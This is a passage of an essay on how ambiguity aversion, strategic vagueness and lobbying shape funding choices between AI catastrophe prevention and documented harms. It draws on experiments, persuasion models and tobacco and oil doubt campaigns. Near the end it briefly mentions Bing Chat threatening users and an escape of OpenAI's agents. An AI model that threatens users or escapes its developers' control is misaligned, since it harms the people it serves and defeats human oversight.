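Ambiguity aversion lowers support for C only in the last two rows. Hardly anyone who neglects AI catastrophe believes their money would probably avert one. Fear of a backfire is a more plausible reason for neglect, especially for someone who worries that regulation will help a less careful rival. But that person doubts the remedy, whereas the usual claim is that people neglect the danger because they don't know how likely it is. People in the second row may neglect the danger because they are ambiguity *seeking*.

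The best laboratory evidence for the usual claim is the finding in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* that ambiguity reduced investment in precaution. This finding deserves some weight because C offers prevention, although people in the same experiment reacted differently when they could buy insurance.

AI also brings benefits, so a voter deciding whether to restrict it may see a mixture of gains and losses. Kocher and colleagues tested a mixed bet, with a one-in-ten chance of losing €10 and a nine-in-ten chance of winning €10. In the direct choice, 58 per cent of 69 people chose the unknown bag, not significantly different from half. On the list, they showed significant ambiguity aversion. If the answer depends on how the experimenter asks the question, it's hard to determine the public's attitude to an ambiguous technology.

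### Climate negotiators and four urns

Most of these experiments used students. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti instead interviewed 80 volunteers from 49 countries at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Only 43 were negotiators, including three heads of delegation. Most of the others came from campaign groups or universities, so the term "policymakers" fits the sample only loosely.

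Each interview took about 15 minutes. The volunteers compared Ellsberg's known urn with three others, and they could say that they were indifferent. They picked a colour to bet on, and a correct bet was worth €50, though only one respondent in fifty would play for real money. The three other urns were:

- a *coin urn*, which held 100 red balls or 100 black ones, depending on the toss of a fair coin;
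- an *expert urn*, about which one expert said that all the balls were red and another, with an equally good record, said that they were all black;
- Ellsberg's *unknown urn*.

Of the 80 people, 46 (57.5 per cent) preferred the known urn to the unknown one, 22 were indifferent and 12 preferred the unknown urn. When 189 students did the same tasks in a laboratory at Bocconi University, 70.4 per cent preferred the known urn.

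Berger and Bosetti used the coin urn to check whether ambiguity aversion is only a mistake about probabilities. The coin urn and the known urn both give an even chance of winning, so someone who prefers one to the other has probably miscalculated or reacted to the coin urn's extra step. If everyone who avoided the unknown urn also avoided the coin urn, ambiguity aversion would seem to come from the same confusion.

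| Attitude to the unknown urn | People | Treated the coin urn and the known urn as equal | Preferred the known urn to the expert urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided it | 46 | 22 | 34 |
| Indifferent | 22 | 17 | 4 |
| Preferred it | 12 | 2 | 3 |

Nearly half of those who avoided the unknown urn handled the coin urn correctly, so a mistake about layered probabilities can't explain all of the aversion. But the mistake and the aversion are connected, because 17 of the 22 people who were neutral towards ambiguity also handled the coin urn correctly. When Berger and Bosetti included attitudes to the coin urn and the expert urn in one statistical model, only the attitude to the expert urn still predicted whether someone was neutral towards ambiguity. They conclude that the aversion largely reflects a preference about probabilities that nobody can establish objectively, and that it isn't necessarily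 irrational.

The conclusion is weakest for the negotiators, whose attitudes matter most. Of the 43 negotiators, 30 were not neutral towards ambiguity, and 23 of those 30 also treated the coin urn differently from the known urn. Of the 37 other delegates, 28 were not neutral, and 11 of those 28 treated the two urns differently. Berger and Bosetti link the difference between the groups to negotiators being less often from rich countries and less skilled with climate forecasts. An official who wanted to adopt negotiators' attitudes would find it hard to tell a considered preference from an error. Even people who treat the coin urn correctly still face objections such as Raiffa's, which apply to people who calculate perfectly.

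The expert urn resembles the AI debate, in which experienced people disagree completely. About half of the volunteers preferred to avoid it, but they were betting on an even chance of a prize, where researchers most often find aversion, so the results don't show how negotiators would react to a small chance of disaster. Berger and Bosetti note that ambiguity aversion leads to larger emissions cuts in models of climate policy, so if negotiators applied the attitude they showed in Paris to the climate as a whole, they would cut emissions more.

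### Headlines about extinction

Another possible explanation for the neglect of one problem is that people can worry about only so much, so talk of extinction distracts them from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

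In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, each group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

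Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, there was one sign of distraction. The rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third study, it rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

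In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe and AI more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. This suggests that people may put documented harms first for a simpler reason than ambiguity aversion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is less likely than fraud and no worse should fund D, whatever she thinks about unknown odds. The ministry considers funding C only because it counts a catastrophe as a hundred times worse than all documented harm. A ten-point scale may not show a difference that large, because people who give job losses an eight can't give extinction more than a ten.

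Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not how governments divide their budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their result as evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from documented harms, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding, regulators' attention or the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

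Campaigners have tried to explain why warnings about extinction don't move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and report that public concern rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how extinction relates to their own lives. All three explanations could be true of someone who is neutral towards ambiguity.

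### Testing the claim directly

None of these AI studies varied what people were told about the probability of a catastrophe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer, because it asks respondents how predictable AI's consequences are and how strongly they agree that AI requires regulation. But a link between the two answers wouldn't show that ambiguity causes support for regulation, since people who find AI unpredictable may also expect it to do more harm.

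Researchers could test this directly with the ministry's problem. They would tell some people that the probability of catastrophe is 2 per cent, and others that it is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent, with a best estimate of 2. They would also tell half of each group that a safety programme cuts the danger by a fifth, and the other half that it cuts it by anything from nothing to 40 per cent. Everyone would then divide a budget between that programme and one that prevents a known amount of fraud. If the usual claim is right, people will give less to safety when the danger is vague. If they think like the player with the debt, they will give more when the danger is vague, but less when the safety programme's effect is vague.

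The researchers would also have to ask each person for a best guess. Someone who hears "between 0.1 and 10 per cent" may ignore the stated estimate and settle on about 5 per cent, which is above the ministry's break-even point. She would then favour the safety programme because she thinks the probability is that high, and the researchers could mistake this for ambiguity aversion.

### From small bets to public catastrophes

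Even a clear laboratory result might not apply to AI policy. The smallest chance that Kocher and colleagues used for their bets was about 10 per cent, which is the top of the ministry's range and a hundred times higher than the bottom. Their participants risked €20 that the experimenters had just given them, and some may have thought of losing it as merely failing to win, but nobody can think of extinction that way.

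Participants also knew that they could look inside the unknown bag when the session ended, so the uncertainty would last about an hour. If no AI catastrophe happens, officials may never learn whether the danger was 0.1 or 10 per cent. Unlike the participants, however, officials can change the odds. An experiment with a fixed bag measures how people feel about an ambiguous danger, but not how much they trust a programme meant to reduce it.

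Officials may also react to unknown odds in their own field differently than they do in urn tasks. Berger and Bosetti deliberately left climate change out of their urn tasks, and acknowledge that people may treat unknown odds differently when they feel competent to judge them. A regulator who has spent years on AI might be more willing to act on her own estimate of a risk than to bet on an urn she knows nothing about. She might also be more cautious than she is with her own money, because she has to answer to the public for mistakes.

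Kocher and colleagues also let participants choose their colours before they knew what the bets were, so that nobody could load the bag against them. A minister has no such protection, because some of the people who tell her how uncertain the danger is will gain or lose from her decision.

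## When someone gains by widening the range

A minister who asks how uncertain the danger is will hear from people with a stake in her answer. Programme C might require AI companies to accept inspections they don't want and pay for research that safety organisations would like to do. If she follows maxmin, either group can influence her choice by changing which figures she treats as credible, without persuading her that her best guess is wrong.

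### Changing the decision without changing the best guess

Suppose officials are unsure about both the hazard and the effect of C. Their best guesses are 2 per cent for the hazard and 20 per cent for the effect, and nobody disputes either. Under maxmin they fund C if 1,000 times the highest hazard times the lowest effect is more than the 6 units that D saves.

| Highest credible hazard | Lowest credible effect of C | Worst expected loss with D | Worst expected loss with C | Maxmin choice |
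|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 104 | 100 | C |
| 10% | 5% | 104 | 105 | D |
| 5% | 10% | 54 | 55 | D |

Suppose the ministry starts with figures of 10 and 10 per cent, and a company wants to avoid the inspections. The company pays a consultant to list reasons the inspections might work less well than expected, and the consultant concludes that nobody can rule out an effect as small as 5 per cent. The officials still expect a 20 per cent effect, but they now fund D.

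Suppose the highest hazard the ministry initially finds credible is 5 per cent, and a research organisation wants a grant from programme C. It publishes a scenario detailed enough to convince officials that a 10 per cent hazard is credible. They still think 2 per cent is most likely, but they switch from D to C. Here officials act against the catastrophe because they are alarmed about the hazard, whereas doubt about the remedy would stop them from acting.

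Neither party has to lie. The consultant's reasons may be good, and "nobody can rule it out" is true of most things nobody has measured. Officials therefore can't protect themselves just by checking for false statements.

The parties can also respond to each other. Once the lowest effect is 5 per cent, the research organisation can bring the ministry back to C by convincing officials that the hazard could exceed 12 per cent. If the company then gets the lowest effect down to 3 per cent, the hazard has to exceed 20 per cent. The company has the advantage, because once officials accept that C might do nothing, no hazard is high enough to make them fund it.

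Manipulation doesn't always lead to a worse decision. At the best guesses, D has the lower expected loss by 2 units, so the company has pushed the ministry towards the programme it would have funded without ambiguity aversion. If the best guess for the hazard were 4 per cent, C would be better by 2 units, and the same lobbying would push the ministry towards the worse programme.

The smooth ambiguity model is harder to manipulate in this way. Suppose the consultant persuades officials to give a one-in-twenty chance to C having no effect, while they still expect a 20 per cent effect on average. In the earlier example with two camps of experts, C's equivalent loss rises only from 40.6 to about 40.7, still well below D's 45.8. A lobbyist would have to influence the weights instead, which may not be very difficult because officials have little evidence for any particular weights.

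A ministry that relies on a single best guess is also vulnerable, since a small weight on a very high estimate can raise its average a lot. But unlike officials using maxmin, its officials have to say how much weight they gave the new estimate, so critics can challenge that weight.

### Being vague on purpose

The consultant and the research organisation both offered reasons, but economists have also studied what a party can achieve by presenting evidence that the listener can't interpret. In *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2018; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2019), Beauchêne, Li and Li imagine a drug company that wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug always works, but the generic may not. The scores below are invented to fit their assumptions and already account for price.

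| Physician's score | Generic works | Generic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribes the brand-name drug | 70 | 70 |
| Prescribes the generic | 100 | 40 |

The physician thinks there is exactly a 20 per cent chance that the generic fails, so she values it at 88 and prescribes it. She would be indifferent between the drugs if that chance were 50 per cent.

The company can pay for a test of the generic and choose its design. If the physician knows how the test works, the company's best design reports "fails" whenever the generic fails and also in a quarter of the cases where it works. A report of "fails" then raises the chance of failure to 50 per cent, which leaves the physician indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the company wants. The test reports "fails" 40 per cent of the time, and the company can't do better with any test that she understands.

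It can do better by leaving her unsure how to read the result. Suppose the test is always accurate, but the physician doesn't know whether its labels are swapped. Either report, "works" or "fails", could then mean that the generic certainly works or that it certainly fails. If she follows maxmin, she values the generic at 40 after either report and prescribes the brand-name drug every time.

Whatever the report says, the physician's exact estimate of 20 per cent has become a range from 0 to 100 per cent. The ministry's estimate widened in the same way when officials couldn't agree whether AI incidents made a catastrophe more or less likely, but here someone has caused the confusion deliberately. The physician ends up with a score of 70, when she could have had 88 by ignoring the report. A less cautious physician, with a pessimism weight below one half, would avoid this loss because she would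 keep prescribing the generic.

Beauchêne, Li and Li's general result doesn't need a test this extreme. Two possible readings are enough for the company to do as well as it can. In another example, the company sells both an old, safe drug and a more profitable new one. It can get the physician to prescribe the new drug half the time with a test she understands, and about two-thirds of the time with an ambiguous one. The company dislikes ambiguity too, and it doesn't know which reading is right. It protects itself with "synonyms", different reports that lead the physician to the same beliefs. With enough of them, it can make its chance of a sale about the same under either reading.

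The trick depends on the physician reconsidering after she sees the report. In *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020), a different paper with the same main title, the economist Xiaoyu Cheng assumes that she chooses a plan in advance and keeps to it. The company then gains nothing from ambiguity if both sides follow maxmin. The physician's scores show why:

| Plan | If the labels are right | If the labels are reversed |
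|---|---|---|
| Always prescribe the generic | 88 | 88 |
| Do what the report suggests | 94 | 64 |
| Always prescribe the brand-name drug | 70 | 70 |

The plan with the best worst case is to prescribe the generic whatever the report says.

*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) uses the smooth model and finds that a sender can sometimes gain from ambiguity even when the listener keeps to her plan. But the sender never gains from it if the listener has only two options. A ministry that must choose between C and D, and that publishes in advance what it will do after each possible report, would be safe in this model. It might lose that protection if it could also split the budget. The model's listener starts with an exact probability, whereas the ministry starts with a range, so the result is encouraging for officials but doesn't guarantee that they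 are protected.

Deliberate ambiguity can help the listener too. Cheng and colleagues describe a bank regulator who designs stress tests and wants to stop investors from speculating after a bad result. The test might be fully informative or worthless, and nobody knows which. An ambiguity-averse investor acts as if the worthless test were more likely than she thinks it is, so a bad result alarms her less. The regulator can therefore make the informative test more likely than it otherwise could, and both do better.

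*Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011; published in *Econometrica* in 2014) shows how an authority could use ambiguity to change what people do. The example is an urn that holds 60 balls of one kind (say red) and 30 of another (say blue). Each ball also carries a letter, X or Y. Either all the red balls are X and all the blue ones are Y, or the reverse. Bet A pays $2 on red and $1 on blue. Bet B pays $3 on red and nothing on blue.

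Before the draw, a player who follows maxmin prefers bet B because it is worth $2 on average, compared with $1.67 for A. Then she learns the letter on the ball. Either letter could mean that the ball is certainly red or that it is certainly blue, so the worst case is $1 for A and nothing for B, and she takes A. In Bose and Renou's version, A corresponds to telling an authority the truth and B to lying, so the ambiguity makes her honest. They also show that a seller could use the same method to capture all of the buyers' gains from trade. Like the drug company, the authority and the seller need people to change their minds once they hear the message.

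### Doubt as an excuse

People can also exploit ambiguity to deceive themselves. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) ran experiments in which one person chose how to share money with another who had no say. One option was roughly equal. The other was less generous and made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery with a 50% chance of paying out.

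People chose the unfair option more often when the lottery was ambiguous than when they knew the odds, although the real chances were the same. They also overestimated what the recipient could expect to get from the ambiguous lottery. This is the opposite of ambiguity aversion, and it occurred when a favourable view of unknown odds let people justify keeping more money. The extra unfairness disappeared when Haisley and Weber held people to the attitudes towards ambiguity they had expressed earlier, when they had nothing to justify.

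Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, doubt that ambiguity is special as an excuse for not giving. They note that Haisley and Weber asked people to estimate the effects of decisions they had already made, so some of the optimism may have come from self-serving memory. Their own experiment measures only choices. They first found the donation that each person considered as good as receiving €10 herself. Then they offered gambles that paid either her or the charity, and measured what each gamble was worth to her in money for herself and in money for the charity. Someone who isn't making excuses should discount a gamble by the same proportion either way, so someone who discounts a gamble for the charity more heavily when she could keep money instead is using the uncertainty as a reason not to give.

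Garcia and colleagues found that people used uncertainty as an excuse to give less, especially when it concerned what giving would cost them. People gave less when the odds were ambiguous than when the odds were known. But once the researchers separated genuine dislike of ambiguity from excuses, known odds served as an excuse about as well as unknown ones.

These experiments involved small sums and no officials. Still, they suggest that a minister who prefers D because it pleases voters might sincerely come to doubt that C works, even if nobody lobbies her. If Garcia and colleagues are right, giving her exact odds wouldn't stop this, since a known chance of failure is an equally convenient reason to choose D.

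### Tobacco and climate

Some industries have set out to create doubt, and their internal papers describe how. In 1969, a document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson proposed using advertisements to answer critics of smoking. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, it included the line "Doubt is our product", since doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. Three years later, in a memo also reproduced by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described its strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". That closely matches widening a range without disputing the best guess.

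The oil industry made similar plans for climate change. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, planned for "victory" to come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and that recognition became conventional wisdom (API, 1998). Walker (1998) sent the plan to the planning team for comments as *Draft Global Climate Science Communications plan*, so it is better evidence of intentions than of later actions. Testimony to the US Senate Budget Committee quotes an Exxon strategy from 1988 and 1989 to emphasise uncertainty about the greenhouse effect, and a 1991 aim of the coal and electricity industries to present global warming as theory, not fact.

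These campaigns raised doubts about the danger. That shouldn't help an industry against a maxmin regulator who cares about total outcomes, because she ignores the low end of her range. The strategy makes sense if the audience wants proof of harm before it acts, or if it applies maxmin to the difference its own action makes.

Researchers can write confidently about the tobacco industry's motives because they have its files. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million documents that tobacco companies created. One is a July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that senior executives knew the dangers of smoking by then. Without such papers, a critic could have shown that the companies kept asking for more research, but not that they already believed smoking was harmful when they asked.

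### Do companies ask for evidence in order to delay?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for more evidence about AI could have the same effect. It cites the debate over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, saying that rules should rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to wait until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

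For the ministry, this demand lowers the top of the hazard range. If officials accept only hazards that researchers have measured, they may exclude a figure of 10 per cent. If the highest remaining hazard is 5 per cent and the lowest effect is 10 per cent, they fund D.

Casper and colleagues make their most specific charge against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article. By their count, five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had helped to found AI or data companies. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors, whom it didn't name, had unlisted affiliations.

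That conduct is documented and fair to criticise. It doesn't show that the five wanted to delay regulation, and twelve other authors have no such tie. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, objects to forecasts of extinction on grounds a person can hold in good faith. The article asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and it supported incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues warn against a one-dimensional view of the people they criticise, and they thank two of the article's authors for discussions.

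Casper and colleagues also present three quotations and invite readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the 2024 letter against SB 1047, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. They are hard to tell apart. But an honest person who thinks the evidence is weak would write much the same sentence as a lobbyist who wants to delay, so the resemblance is weak evidence of anyone's motive.

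Lobbying records don't settle the question of motive either. In the United States, companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not what they argue in meetings or whether they believe it.

Their case is stronger where it doesn't depend on motive. Companies control much of the evidence that they ask others to produce. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report explaining how they arose. An official who hears that there is no evidence of some danger should ask who would have had to publish that evidence. Secrecy can favour either programme, though. Hiding dangerous incidents keeps the top of the hazard range down, which favours D, while hiding the failures of a company's own safeguards keeps the lowest effect of C up, which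 favours C.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from *process* rules, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and let outsiders assess risks. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it's a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. An opponent can reply that paperwork is a burden and that reporting duties may later lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that the burden is usually light, and that if reports did lead to stricter rules, it would be because the information had persuaded people.

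This seems right if officials can interpret the reports. If they can't, more reports may only widen the range. Requiring companies to explain how they ran a test, as well as what it found, would help, because the drug company's trick works only while the physician doesn't know how to read the result.

### Do catastrophe claims serve the people who make them?

The opposite charge is that AI companies and safety organisations exaggerate the danger. Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms the companies cause now. Others say large developers want strict rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them.

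In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI also proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A licence would probably cost an established company less than it would cost a newcomer. Casper and colleagues defend their proposals by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. A critic can use the same fact against the proposals, because a law that requires what the leaders already do would add costs mainly for their rivals.

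But gaining from a rule does not prove that someone invented the danger behind it. Altman may have believed that the danger was real and also seen that licences would suit his company. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 is evidence against the charge, since the bill addressed the kind of catastrophe Altman had warned of. Many proposed rules apply only above a certain level of computing power or cost, which exempts the smallest firms but would still burden a company just large enough to compete with the leaders.

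Whether the claims distract people is a separate question from why anyone makes them, since a sincere claim could distract regulators and a cynical attempt to distract them could fail. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the claims distracted individual readers.

Safety organisations have interests too. A group that studies catastrophes will find it easier to raise money if donors think a catastrophe is likely, and its staff probably joined because they already thought so. This gives officials a reason to check its estimates, just as a company's profits give them a reason to check the company's estimates.

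Officials can test how much the charge matters by leaving out every estimate from someone with a stake. A highest hazard of 10 per cent would probably remain, because it matches the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. Officials would drop most of the much higher figures mentioned earlier, of 50 and 70 per cent, because they came from people who work or used to work at AI companies. If the lowest effect of C is 5 per cent, a maxmin ministry funds D at a highest hazard of 10 per cent and C at 50 per cent. Its decision could then depend on whether a researcher who warns about her own employer's technology counts as an interested party. It's hard to see why she should, unless she gains from the warning.

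### Safeguards and what they cost

Disclosing funding is the easiest protection. Carpenter and colleagues, for example, acknowledge on the first page of their proposal for writing catastrophe scenarios that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund supported the research. Readers who know that Open Philanthropy has funded a lot of work on AI catastrophe can take that support into account. The five researchers with company ties could have given their readers the same chance.

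Disclosure helps officials decide whom to check, but not how far to adjust an estimate, and some readers will dismiss a sound argument because of who paid for it. Excluding everyone with a stake would do much more harm, because the remaining panel might know too little to set a range. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for, or taken money from, large technology companies.

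Officials can also fix the ranges and publish how they will use them before anyone knows which programme a given figure would favour. Haisley and Weber's result supports this, since people behaved more fairly when their earlier attitudes bound them. Cheng's result also supports it, because the drug company could not exploit a physician who kept to her plan.

If officials fix the range early, they may ignore real news. Suppose that in June 2026 the ministry had fixed its highest hazard at 10 per cent, with a lowest effect of 5 per cent, and so funded D. On the earlier rough calculation, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July could have raised that hazard to about 16 per cent, and at that level maxmin favours C. A ministry could list in advance the kinds of event that would make it reconsider the range, though it won't think of all of them. Fixing the range early also moves the lobbying to the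 meeting where officials set it, which fewer people may be watching.

Another safeguard is to require the same standard of evidence for both ends of every range. If a research organisation has to name the steps behind a high hazard estimate, a company that says inspections might achieve almost nothing should have to explain how they would fail. Otherwise officials can reach whichever answer they like by being strict about one figure and lenient about the other.

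An equal standard can still favour one programme over the other. The invented figures below show how the choice could change as officials relax the standard for both ranges together.

| Standard of evidence | Highest hazard | Lowest effect of C | Worst-case saving from C, in units | Maxmin choice (D saves 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3% | 15% | 4.5 | D |
| Moderate | 10% | 10% | 10 | C |
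| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 5 | D |

Someone who wants D can sound impartial while arguing for either a very strict standard or a very lenient one. The strict standard excludes the high hazards that make C attractive, and the lenient one admits the possibility that C hardly works. Officials should choose the standard before they work out which programme it favours.

Adversarial review means paying people to attack each estimate. The ministry could ask one team to argue that the lowest effect is too high and another to argue that it is too low, and have a third group with no stake in the outcome decide. Carpenter and colleagues keep scenario writers and underwriters apart for a similar reason.

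Reviewers can also manipulate the ranges. A team that has to attack an estimate will look for the most extreme figure it can defend, so if officials admit every figure that survives the argument, the review will widen the ranges. The side with more money can hire better reviewers unless the ministry pays for both. Review also takes time, and for a company that wants to avoid inspections, delay may be nearly as good as winning. A deadline limits the delay, but the ministry then has to say what happens if the reviewers haven't finished. If it keeps funding D in the meantime, the company gains by adding questions to the review, and if it funds C, the research organisation gains by adding them.
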